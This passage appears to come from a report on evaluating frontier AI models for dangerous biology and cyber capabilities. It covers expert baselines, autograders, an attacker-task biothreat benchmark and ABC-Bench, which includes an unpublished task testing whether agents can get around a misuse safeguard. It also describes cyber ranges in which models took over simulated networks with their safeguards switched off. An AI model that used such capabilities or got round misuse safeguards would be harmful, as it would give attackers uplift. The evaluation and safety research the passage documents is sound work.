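The HPCT results are the most relevant to misuse. VCT does not show whether a model that is good at ordinary virology methods is equally good with the pathogens that worry biosecurity experts most. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat every expert on HPCT, so their ability evidently extends to those pathogens. This supports using VCT as a proxy, although both tests come from the same organisation and have the same format.

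Newer models do not always score higher. GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on World Class Biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly higher on HPCT but lower on the other two tests. Scores can also change between versions of one model. The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World Class Biology, but SecureBio later put GPT-5.6 Sol only about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5.

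Refusals complicate the comparison further. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on MBCT and HPCT when SecureBio counted only the questions each model answered. But Opus 4 refused more than half of the MBCT questions and more than 90% of the HPCT questions, and the ones it answered may have been easier.

### Where the experts still do well

Models have done less well against experts on ProtocolQA, the set of published laboratory protocols with planted errors that Ho and Berg discussed. It is part of LAB-Bench, a set of tests of biology research skills from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question describes the poor result of following the faulty protocol and asks how to fix the procedure. AI Frontiers reported that o3 scored 78% on the multiple-choice version and that human experts averaged 79%.

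OpenAI made the test harder by removing the answer options from 108 questions, so the model must find the error and write a short answer. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience also answered them. OpenAI's expert baseline of 54% is the scientists' 80th-percentile score, so most of them scored lower. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. It may still have outscored many of the scientists, but on VCT an earlier model, GPT-5.5, had already outscored every expert.

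Answer options are one likely reason for the difference. In 2025, o3 scored 78% with options, and in 2026 a much stronger model scored only about half that without them. Choosing the most plausible of several suggested fixes is easier than finding an error unaided, and a novice whose experiment has failed has no such list to choose from.

The lack of answer options can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra did well on another short-answer test, OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench. Its 156 questions cover errors in protocols that scientists wrote down from their own practice and that are not available online. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, and the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%. ProtocolQA's errors are glaring and its protocols are common, which may help scientists more than it helps models. Experts scored much higher on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench, which fits this explanation,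 although different people took the two tests.

Other comparisons from 2025 were also mixed. On BioLP-bench, another test of troubleshooting biology protocols, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% against an expert average of 38%, according to AI Frontiers.

### Results across many tests

A single test may happen to suit models, so it helps to compare several. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models from the preceding three years on eight question sets. The question sets included the text-only part of VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology questions from WMDP, MMLU and GPQA (a set of very difficult science questions).

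The best score on the text-only VCT questions rose more than fourfold over the period, and o3 scored twice as high as the virologists. Without tools, the best models also beat the published expert baselines on GPQA's biology questions and on CloningScenarios, a part of LAB-Bench about multi-step procedures for copying DNA. Scores on ProtocolQA more than doubled, but models had not passed the experts on that test.

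To compare tests of different difficulty, Justen rescaled each score against the expert baseline:

normalised score = (m − e) / (1 − e)

Here m is the model's accuracy and e is the experts' accuracy. A model that matches the experts scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. On the full VCT, o3's 43.8% becomes (0.438 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221), or about 0.28. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% becomes 0.50, halfway between the average expert's score and a perfect score. On multiple-choice ProtocolQA, o3 scores about −0.05.

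Rescaling makes scores easier to compare, but it carries over any fault in the baseline. If the virologists' 22.1% is too low because they were hurried or the answer key contains errors, every normalised VCT score is too high.

*Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*, a RAND study by Dev, Teague and colleagues (2025), also found that leading models approached or exceeded expert performance. This agreement makes it unlikely that the VCT result is a quirk of one set of questions, but it gives less support to conclusions about laboratory work, because nearly all these tests share the same basic limitation. Justen cautioned that most benchmarks measure what models know rather than what they can do.

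### What an expert baseline establishes

An expert baseline shows how a particular group of people did under particular conditions. Whether the result holds for virologists in general depends first on how many took part. Suppose that 8% of virologists could outscore some model. A random group of 36 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them, so a model that outscores all 36 may still score lower than 8% of virologists. OpenAI had only 12 experts for TroubleshootingBench, so the 80th-percentile score depends on two or three people.

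Individual scores are also uncertain, because most experts answer only some of the questions. A virologist who would get 22% of a large set of questions right has about a one in six chance of scoring 40% or more on ten of them. Some of the spread between experts is therefore luck, which tends to push up the score at the 80th percentile. On World Class Biology, the only expert GPT-5.5 did not beat had answered just two questions.

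Working conditions also affect experts' scores. A virologist whose own experiment has failed may think about it for days, look at the cells again and run a quick check. In a timed test about someone else's experiment, the same virologist has less information and much less reason to persist. Longer sessions or bonuses for correct answers might have raised the experts' 22.1% score. By contrast, SecureBio had OpenAI's suggestions for getting the best performance out of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra when it tested them. Its chart of VCT scores averages each model's results over at least ten runs.

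The experts also worked alone, though people in laboratories usually solve problems together. The SecureBio virologist who wrote the VCT announcement recalls showing images and notes to several colleagues for advice as a PhD student. The answer key records what a few experts agreed on, so each virologist's answers are scored against the consensus of a small group. SecureBio suspects that models do well because their training text contains so much of what experts collectively think, and compares the result to the wisdom of crowds.

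The five-statement illustration shows how much a group could gain. Suppose three experts, each 74% accurate per statement, vote on every statement and make independent errors. The majority is right on 83% of statements, which gives a score of about 40%, close to o3's. With five experts, accuracy rises to about 89% and the score to about 54%, matching GPT-5.6 Sol's. Real colleagues share training and make some of the same mistakes, so they would gain less. Even so, a model that beats every individual virologist may be no better than a few of them working together.

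OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, which it made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, compares models with the consensus of a group of experts. OpenAI takes the experts' most common answer to each of the 60 multiple-choice questions, and 80% of these answers are correct. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, but it refused many questions, and counting those refusals as correct raises its score to 90%. The model's true level could therefore be above or below the experts' 80%.

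Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and it acknowledges that expert knowledge may stop being a reliable standard. All-or-nothing marking magnifies any errors in the key. If 5% of the key's judgements were wrong, a model that judged every statement correctly would score about 77% on five-statement questions. When the key's wrong answer is a common misconception, models that repeat it also gain marks.

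Justen suggests having models predict the results of unpublished experiments, so that their answers are checked against measurements instead of expert opinion. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra three new tests that used unpublished laboratory data, and the model fell short of the company's thresholds on all of them. Such tests avoid disputes over the answer key, but OpenAI had no practising expert's score to compare with, so it had to rely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to decide what score should cause concern.

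Even when a baseline exists, testers have to choose a level within it. OpenAI uses roughly the 80th percentile on VCT, 31%, rather than the average of 22.1%. AI Frontiers objects that companies set thresholds so high that a real virologist with enough skill to cause serious harm could fall below them. The objection is strongest when testers treat a low score as reassurance. A model that scores 25% on VCT is below OpenAI's threshold but above the average specialist, so its score is a poor reason to conclude that it could not help.

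### Whether a model that beats experts can advise a novice

SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part in VCT whether a model with expert-level scores on the test would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but every one said they were not using language models in their work at the time. Their expectations were guesses about a tool they had not tried, and their lack of use suggests that expert-level scores had so far changed little in their laboratories.

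Unlike experts, novices may be unable to supply the information that a test question provides. A Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) question describes the experiment, includes the relevant details and often shows the image that matters. A novice may not know which details matter, or may not notice that anything has gone wrong. The test also lists the possible explanations, while a novice who asks an open question has to judge whatever the model proposes and may spend a week following a bad suggestion that an expert could dismiss.

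SecureBio concedes that asking detailed troubleshooting questions takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and AI models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where only experienced guidance will help. VCT uses problems on which people were thought most likely to fail without such guidance. This selection is a good reason to prefer VCT to a general biology quiz, but SecureBio's argument assumes that a beginner can reach that point and then recognise and describe the problem.

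Even the best current model fails about two in five questions under VCT's strict marking. Many of those failures may be small, and a novice in a real conversation could ask follow-up questions or send another image, which the test does not allow. But follow-up questions help only if the novice suspects an error. Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent incorrect advice in transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial, when leading models already outscored most virologists on VCT.

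AI Frontiers draws a much stronger conclusion from the scores. It argues that only a few hundred people have come out of the top virology programmes, and that the chance of a deliberate release grows by orders of magnitude if models give the same skills to hundreds of millions of people. That would follow only if a high VCT score meant that users acquired a virologist's skills, but the VCT tests models on their own, not people using them. Righetti assumed that models do improve users' performance, and estimated a roughly sevenfold rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic.

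VCT better supports a narrower conclusion, that lack of access to expert answers is no longer much of an obstacle for anyone who can describe a virology problem well and get a model to respond. People with some laboratory training probably stand to benefit most, because they can describe what they see and carry out what the model suggests. An example is a graduate student who has started an unfamiliar technique and has nobody nearby to ask.

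## Written answers and computer tasks graded by software

A graduate student learning an unfamiliar technique would ask a model for a plan rather than ask it to choose between five statements. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink argue in *Long-Form Tasks*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that short questions test what a model knows but not whether it can plan well enough to guide someone through a complex experiment. Experts also invent the questions, so it is unclear whether a real user would need the answers. An average score across all of biology can hide one narrow field in which a model is very capable.

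Evaluators have responded with two kinds of test that are closer to real use than multiple choice but take more work to build. In one, the model writes a long answer and an autograder marks it against a rubric. In the other, the model works on a computer, for example by writing code or attacking a practice network, and an ordinary program checks the result. Written answers add a new source of error, because the autograder can be wrong.

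### How well software marks laboratory instructions

In the RAND report *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on biology questions and on writing step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques. An autograder marked the answers against rubrics. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest, and models with better general reasoning tended to do better.

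The autograder matched human experts in preliminary checks, but Persaud and colleagues want a more rigorous study of its accuracy before they draw firm conclusions. They also want to improve the rubrics, including how the rubrics handle the order of steps. Under a rubric that only lists required points, a protocol with two steps swapped would get full marks even though it might fail in the laboratory.

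How impressive parity is depends on how evaluators measure agreement. The simplest measure is the share of marks on which the autograder and an expert agree, but two graders who both award most of the points will often agree by chance. A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each grader awarded the same number of points at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. As an invented example, suppose that an expert and an autograder each judge whether 100 rubric points are present in a model's answers:

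| | Autograder: present | Autograder: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: present | 75 | 5 |
| Expert: absent | 15 | 5 |

The expert and the autograder agree on 80 of the 100 points. The expert awards 80 points and the autograder awards 90. By chance, both would award a point 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and both would withhold it 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 74%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23, which is poor. An autograder that awarded every point without reading the answers would also agree with this expert 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. If both graders had awarded half of the points, 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. For grades on a scale, such as 0 to 10, a weighted version of kappa counts a near miss as partial agreement.

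RAND later measured an autograder's accuracy on 48 answers from the earlier project, which three biologists with doctorates had graded. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used the average error instead of kappa:

error = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − eᵢ| / R

Dev and colleagues measured grading error against the average of three biologists' scores, as a percentage of the scale's range. GPT-4.1's error was 12%, compared with 19% for three research assistants who graded the same answers and had no more than introductory college biology. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The study was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than eight points. These results suggest that GPT-4.1 was about as accurate as the assistants. To judge whether it could replace a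 biologist, we would also need to know how far each biologist's scores were from those of the other two.

Autograding is much faster and cheaper than human grading. An assistant took about four hours to grade the 48 answers and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost about $0.16. Even at online crd-work rates, a person would cost 400 times as much. Evaluators still have to pay experts to write the rubrics and to grade a sample of answers by hand to measure the autograder's error.

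Dev and colleagues compared several ways of running the autograder and found that elaborate methods rarely helped. GPT-4.1 did best with the whole rubric in a single prompt. When it judged each rubric point in a separate prompt, its error rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. Some weaker models did better with separate prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error, for example, fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. Software that automatically rewrote the grading instructions raised GPT-4o's error from 13.1% to 28.3%.

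A grader can also be useless despite a low average error. Dev and colleagues tested the same methods on 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. Biologists had graded the logs from 0 to 6. With the original rubric, GPT-4.1's error was only 3.8% of the scale. With the rewritten instructions, four of the five models had exactly the same error, 18.8%, probably because they gave every log the same grade. A grader that does this can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Kappa would reveal the problem, because it is 0 when every grade is the same.

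The 48 biology answers all came from Mistral-7B, a small open model far weaker than the models evaluators worry about now. Stronger models write longer, more plausible answers with mistakes that are harder to spot, so the 12% error may not apply to them.

### Lenient marks for good answers

Pencharz and colleagues checked their autograder on good answers and found it too lenient. Their tasks require complete instructions for a scientific project, which an expert would need several hours to write. A good answer is more than 3,000 tokens long, about ten times as long as an answer to a short question. In their published example, the model has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants through pollen.

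The autograder scores each answer from 0 to 10. To reach a given level, an answer must meet all the requirements for that level and every level below it. A score of 5 or more means the plan is feasible. One basic omission can limit an otherwise excellent answer to 2, so the autograder also awards partial credit for each requirement the answer meets. It grades every answer ten times and reports the median.

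On the petunia task, the autograder judged 86% of the answers from o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, to be feasible. Pencharz and colleagues then had human experts review a small sample of the passing answers, and the experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. The experts kept closely to the rubric, which required the answer to name the specific piece of DNA that would carry the new gene into the plant. Many answers mentioned only a generic one, which the autograder tended to accept. If the same share of all o1-preview's passing answers deserved lower scores, and all of those scores fell below 5, only about a quarter of its answers would have been feasible.

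Grading each answer ten times does little to prevent this, because repetition averages out random errors but not consistent leniency. Pencharz and colleagues could drop the requirement or state it more strictly, but they have to find such problems one at a time and repeat most of the work for each new task. They say their scores correlated strongly with experts' grades after several rounds of revision. The autograder still occasionally credited answers with information they did not contain, and it could not check facts.

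The experts did not grade the answers that had failed, so the sample could reveal only marks that were too lenient. Autograded scores can also be too low, for instance when a model proposes a valid method that the rubric does not anticipate. Evaluators could then wrongly rule out a dangerous capability.

Rubrics that only add marks can also reward padding, because a model can score well by mentioning everything that might be relevant. SecureBio's World Class Biology, a question set on rare specialist knowledge, therefore has must-not-have criteria as well as must-have ones. For example, if a question asks why an experiment failed, a model that lists ten possible causes will probably include the right one, but a must-not-have criterion can penalise it for also recommending a step that would ruin the next attempt. The score then better reflects what a novice needs, because a novice cannot tell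 which suggestions to ignore. These criteria catch only the mistakes that the question writers foresaw.

### Questions built from an attacker's tasks

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) started from what an attacker would have to do, whereas most biology question sets start from scientific topics. They divided an attack with bacteria into broad categories, the categories into elements, and the elements into tasks. For each task they wrote queries, which are things an attacker might need to find out, and later turned these into prompts for a model. The categories include non-scientific ones, such as choosing a target and keeping the plan secret. The framework also allows for attackers with different levels of skill.

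The resulting Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark has 1,010 prompts in nine categories. Its developers wanted to measure uplift over a web search, so they kept only prompts that a person could not easily answer with ordinary search tools. A prompt could qualify for any of four reasons:

- The information might not be on the web at all.
- The question was too complex for simple searches and needed further analysis.
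- The information was probably available, but finding all of it could take several hours.
- The search gave an inaccurate answer.

As with the Virology Capabilities Test, leaving out what people can easily look up brings the set closer to measuring uplift. However, the four reasons correspond to very different amounts of help. A model that saves a determined attacker several hours of searching provides much less uplift than one that supplies information the attacker could not have found.

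Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tested the set on one open model, whose name they withheld. They had 15 specialists in microbiology, biodefence or the covert operations of terrorists and states grade about 200 to 400 answers each, because they consider autograders unsuitable for long, open-ended answers on this subject. Because the set has no answer key, a leaked copy would reveal less and models cannot memorise the answers. But every new model needs another round of expert grading, so the set is much slower and more expensive to reuse than a multiple-choice test.

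The specialists rated accuracy, completeness and hazard to the public on scales from 0 to 10. After the researchers took steps to reduce refusals, the model refused only about 8% of prompts. The typical answer was mostly correct but too incomplete to use. Answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for hazard. On the completeness scale, a 4 means that an answer covers some relevant steps but is still unlikely to be detailed enough for someone to carry out the task.

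Ackerman and colleagues found that 10% of answers scored at least 6 on all three scales, and 1% scored at least 8 on all three. They concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk and gave it an overall grade of B+ or A−, depending on whether the cut-off was 6 or 8.

The letter grades are hard to interpret. The model got an A for hazard at the lower cut-off even though the specialists rated nearly 18% of its answers at 6 or higher. Ackerman and colleagues also report that 47.6% of all answers were either hazardous or both accurate and complete, but they put the share above 75% in each of the nine categories, which is impossible if the categories make up the whole. The overall figure fits the separate scores for hazard and completeness, so the error is probably in the breakdown by category.

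Another weakness is that Ackerman and colleagues discarded any specialist's rating that was more than a quarter of the scale from the median for that answer. This barely changed the medians, but it removed the disagreements that would have shown how reliable the grading was. Reliability matters here because the specialists had no answer key.

The pilot's claim about uplift depends on the search filter, since no one used the model's answers to do anything. One result casts some doubt on the filter. Among prompts whose answers were possibly not on the web, the specialists rated 90% of the model's answers 6 or higher for accuracy. If the information had not been public, a model that learned mostly from public text should have struggled with these prompts. Perhaps the searchers missed the information, the model worked it out from related facts, or the specialists accepted plausible answers they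 could not check.

### Biology tasks that a program can check

If the model produces computer code or a DNA sequence instead of prose, ordinary software can test whether the output meets the specification, without a second language model. SecureBio built ABC-Bench on this principle, and large AI companies use it to test models before release. The benchmark has three tasks (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026, *ABC-Bench*). In one, an AI agent divides a DNA sequence into shorter pieces that a supplier can manufacture and a laboratory can join together. In another, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces. The third tests whether an agent can get around a safeguard against misuse, and Liu and colleagues do not publish its prompt.

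The agents can write and run code, and in the robot task they can also search the web and try their program in a simulator before submitting it. The grading software checks separate criteria and gives partial credit. For the robot task, it checks whether the program runs, uses the right equipment, calculates the right volumes and sets the right incubation. Grading the same submission again gives the same score.

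Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology or cloning experience, and two years of programming in Python. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. They were paid $200 per completed task, so the 34 submissions behind the expert baseline cost about $6,800 in fees. This is cheap compared with a laboratory trial, but it covered only 9 to 13 experts per task.

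| | Designing DNA pieces | Programming the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 73% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 73% |
| Expert average | 33% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the DNA design attempts, and its perfect score covers only the rest. On the safeguard task, several models refused every attempt. Those that mostly cooperated scored between 39% and 78%, and the experts averaged 22%. Liu and colleagues think the models did worse on this task because no published method exists for it, whereas the other two tasks draw on well-documented procedures.

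The expert averages are misleading because few experts can have scored close to them. On the DNA design task, a model that scored 75% ranked above only seven of the 12 experts. The other five must have scored at least about 75%, and since the average was only 33%, the seven must have scored close to zero. The experts seem either to have solved most of the task or to have failed almost completely. Kimi K2.5 did far better than the average expert but no better than the experts whose solutions worked.

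Programming probably explains many of the failures. Liu and colleagues corrected simple typing errors before scoring but still found faulty program logic as well as mistakes in biology. They acknowledge that a biologist would normally design DNA pieces by hand or with a dedicated design tool, not by writing a Python script. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* adds that models outpaced the experts most consistently at coding. The results are good evidence that models can do these tasks, but weaker evidence that they know more biology than people with PhDs.

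A program that passes in a simulator may still fail on a real robot, so Liu and colleagues ran a laboratory test. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a leading model at the time of the experiment in June 2025, and a commercial kit that included harmless test DNA. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, photographs of the robot's work surface and the locations of the materials. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. When the program failed to load, the assistant gave the model the error message, and the model usually fixed the problem in one attempt. Sequencing confirmed that the robot joined the DNA correctly in all three trials.

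The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated test. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always check its own work in the simulated test, while in the laboratory a human assistant kept sending it error messages until the program loaded. An automatic test without this feedback can therefore underestimate what a model and a person can do together, even if the person only copies and pastes. People also set up the robot, grew the cells that received the DNA and arranged the sequencing, and the laboratory trials do not show that a novice could have done this work. Three successes with a standard kit also do not rule out a substantial failure rate.

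### Choosing a tool and using it

Scientists increasingly use specialised software, much of it based on AI, to design proteins and predict the effects of mutations. These programs can be hard to use without training, but an AI agent could remove that barrier by operating them. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether agents can identify which tool suits a job and whether they can run one.

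This RAND team's knowledge test has 61 questions. In 32 of them, the question simply describes a function, such as predicting the structure of a protein, and the other 29 describe a specific design goal that carries some risk. The agents answered each question twice, once by choosing from a list of 53 tools and once with no list. Guessing from so many options would rarely succeed, but six of the seven models scored above 80% on the simple questions with the list, and all seven did only slightly worse without it. By contrast, scores on ProtocolQA dropped sharply when OpenAI removed the answer options. An agent can look up a suitable tool, and all the agents could search the web.

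Scores were lower on the questions about design goals, partly because several models refused many of them. Models that answered nearly everything also scored lower on these questions, but the other group's questions are different, so these may be harder.

Lee and colleagues chose two tools for the practical test. EVEscape predicts how mutations affect the immune system's recognition of a virus, and ESM3 designs proteins. In the EVEscape task, Lee and colleagues removed some published results from the tool's files, and the agents had to regenerate them and calculate a total to within 0.01 of the correct value. In the ESM3 task, the agents had to run the software to redesign a known protein. Lee and colleagues checked whether the agents had followed a sensible procedure, but they did not check whether the protein would work and made no proteins in a laboratory.

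Most agents that attempted the EVEscape task succeeded on some attempts but not all. Many failures came from a single data-handling mistake, and Lee and colleagues think a diligent user who asked follow-up questions could have caught many of them, even without knowing the software. Reliability also depended on the protein. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not consistently help, probably because most errors had little to do with biology.

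The study is not a good test of whether knowledge of the tools predicts the ability to use them. Nearly all the models scored so high on the simple questions that those scores hardly separate them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which Lee and colleagues expected to be among the strongest, mostly refused the EVEscape task or were blocked by safety filters. Even if none had refused, a correlation across only seven models would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The results do show that agents that can usually name the right tool may still run one unreliably, so a high score on the questions does not establish practical skill.

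### Cyber questions and simulated networks

Cybersecurity is the easiest field in which to test the dangerous task itself. A tester can set up a computer system in an isolated environment (a sandbox) and let a model attack it. In a common format called capture the flag, the tester hides a string of text that the model can read only if it breaks in. Software compares the submitted string with the stored one, so there is no rubric to interpret. A cyber range extends this to a simulated network of several machines, where the attacker has to get from one to the next.

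Scores on cyber questions have risen fairly steadily. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, they rose from 55% for GPT-4 in 2024 to 90% for Grok 4.6 in 2026. Results on the hardest simulated networks changed much more abruptly. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that these two OpenAI models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed, with no human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

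These are different models from the ones with published WMDP scores, so the comparison is loose, but there is a simple reason to expect such a jump. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the attack about 4% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the attack 21% of the time, and at 99%, 74% of the time. An improvement of nine percentage points per step would look modest on a question set, but here it makes an attack that almost always fails likely to succeed. This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because a real agent can often retry a failed step. Long attacks also depend heavily on noticing and recovering from mistakes, which multiple-choice questions do not test.

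Low scores on cyber questions can also be misleading, even though low scores are where question sets are supposed to be most useful. In Meta's small comparison, the model with the lowest WMDP score solved the most hacking exercises. This is a reason not to treat a low score as proof that a model is harmless, especially when testers can also run the exercises.

The institute's network was a demanding test. Its designers had hardened it and had not deliberately planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, which is far more than a multiple-choice question costs but cheap for a test so close to the real task. The figure also gives a rough idea of what an attacker with similar access to the model would pay for computing.

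Even with objective grading, the result depends on how the testers set up the exercise. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, so the runs show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended, which may have made the network easier to take over. The simulated company had no security staff, so a model that can take over the undefended network in every run might still fail against people trying to detect and stop it.

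## Statistical studies of scores and their errors

Most scores for hazardous knowledge are averages over many questions, and an average doesn't show which questions the model got right. A model that correctly answers only the 50 easiest questions in a set of 100 gets the same score as one that correctly answers only the 50 hardest. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In 2026, several research groups applied it to tests of AI safety and hazardous biology.

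### Ability, difficulty and information

A common version of the theory gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets c at 1/k for a question with k options and at zero for a written answer. It should be higher for questions whose answers can be inferred from the options alone, as many in WMDP can. Software fits the formula by searching for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed answers most probable.

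In an invented example, two four-option questions both have a = 1.5 and c = 0.25. The easy one has a difficulty of −1 and the hard one a difficulty of 2, on a scale where 0 is the average ability of the models tested.

| Model's ability (θ) | Chance on the easy question | Chance on the hard question |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 63% | 26% |
| 0 | 86% | 29% |
| 1 | 96% | 39% |
| 2 | 99% | 63% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 86% |

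A model of ability 2 is more likely to succeed than a model of ability 1 by less than three percentage points on the easy question and by 24 on the hard one. Testers would need about 230 questions like the easy one to tell the two models apart with reasonable confidence, but only about 33 like the hard one. The easy question does separate weak models well, such as those of abilities −1 and 0, whose correct answers to the hard question are mostly lucky guesses.

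Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a simpler formula without c. The information that a question provides about a model is then

I(θ) = a² · P · (1 − P)

The information a question provides is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of success. This product is 0.25 when the model has an even chance and about 0.01 when it has a 99% chance, so the question provides about 25 times as much information in the first case. Adaptive testing software uses this relationship by picking each new question to suit its current estimate of the test-taker's ability.

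The method can also expose faulty questions. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones do, the answer key may be wrong.

### Saturation

A test saturates when most of its questions are easy for every leading model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites Akhtar and colleagues, who found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. According to Ho and Berg, even biology benchmarks designed to measure practical laboratory skills had saturated rapidly by 2025. A test can remain unsaturated after models outscore experts. The best models beat every virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test, but they score around 60%, so the test can still distinguish between models.

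An average score can hide how few of a test's items still distinguish between systems. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines SWE-bench, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The top ten systems all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguish between them. Some of the 51 may be faulty, but many are probably just hard, since people had rated a third of them as more than an hour's work.

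Item response theory can fail to show that questions no longer separate the best models if the fit includes many old models. Across all 134 systems on the SWE-bench leaderboard, the tasks that no longer separated the top ten had a higher average discrimination (2.52) than the tasks that still did (1.82). Those tasks separated 2023 systems from 2025 systems very well but did not separate the 2025 systems from each other. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs questions that are informative about that model, so the comparison group has to consist of recent models.

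The obvious remedy is to write harder questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that many people can write easy and medium questions, but hard ones require scarce specialists who can also establish the right answer where experts disagree. SecureBio is not very concerned about this. Its tests usually last a few generations of models, and testers can link the results of an old test to those of its successor if some models take both. Frequent replacement, however, leaves less time to validate each test.

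Evaluators can also look at how models reach their correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* simulated saturation with older models and tests in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers kept only questions that three leading models from one half-year had all answered correctly. They then tried to predict how well the next half-year's models would do on harder questions, using only transcripts of those models' correct answers to the easy ones. The best method, in which a language model compared transcripts in pairs, had an average squared error about a fifth of the baseline's.

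That baseline was weak, however, because it assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones, so any method that accounted for general progress would have beaten it. In mathematics and science, the pairwise method failed to beat even this baseline in four of the ten periods tested. It also underestimated the first models that reason at length, in early 2025, when an early warning would have been most valuable. In cybersecurity, the error nearly quadrupled when the researchers hid the models' reasoning, which developers of closed models often withhold.

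### Biology benchmarks

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study published in August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues examined what AI can do now that it could not do before. They applied item response theory to benchmarks of dual-use biology, meaning biology with both legitimate and harmful uses, and combined the statistical estimates with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks. Many tasks no longer provided useful information, but a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separated models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks".

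Part of this result is almost inevitable, because models that already answer the easy questions can improve only on the hard ones. More importantly, the hard tasks on which models improved are also the ones thought to matter for misuse. The link between those tasks and misuse comes from theory, and only trials with people could confirm it.

A total score would make such gains look small. Suppose leading models always answer 70 of the 100 questions in a set correctly, and a new model raises the success rate on the other 30 from 30% to 60%. The total score rises only from 79% to 88%, although the success rate has doubled on the questions where improvement was still possible.

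*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP with results from 29 models. The questions varied more in discrimination (how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones) than those in any of the five other benchmarks studied, so a small number of questions provided most of the information about how models differ. An adaptive test of 78 questions, 6% of the set, ranked models in almost the same order as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). But 78 questions picked at random reached 0.86, so most of the saving came from the set's redundancy and only a little from careful selection.

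Spagliardi and colleagues also considered WMDP-Bio less prone to ceiling effects than some other benchmarks, because no model had a safety score above 95%. This is weak evidence, because they counted a wrong answer as the safe response. A safety score above 95% would require a model to get fewer than 5% of the questions right, when blind guessing gets 25%. Saturation of hazardous knowledge would appear as very low safety scores. Grok 4.5's 90.9% accuracy on the biology questions would be a safety score of about 9%.

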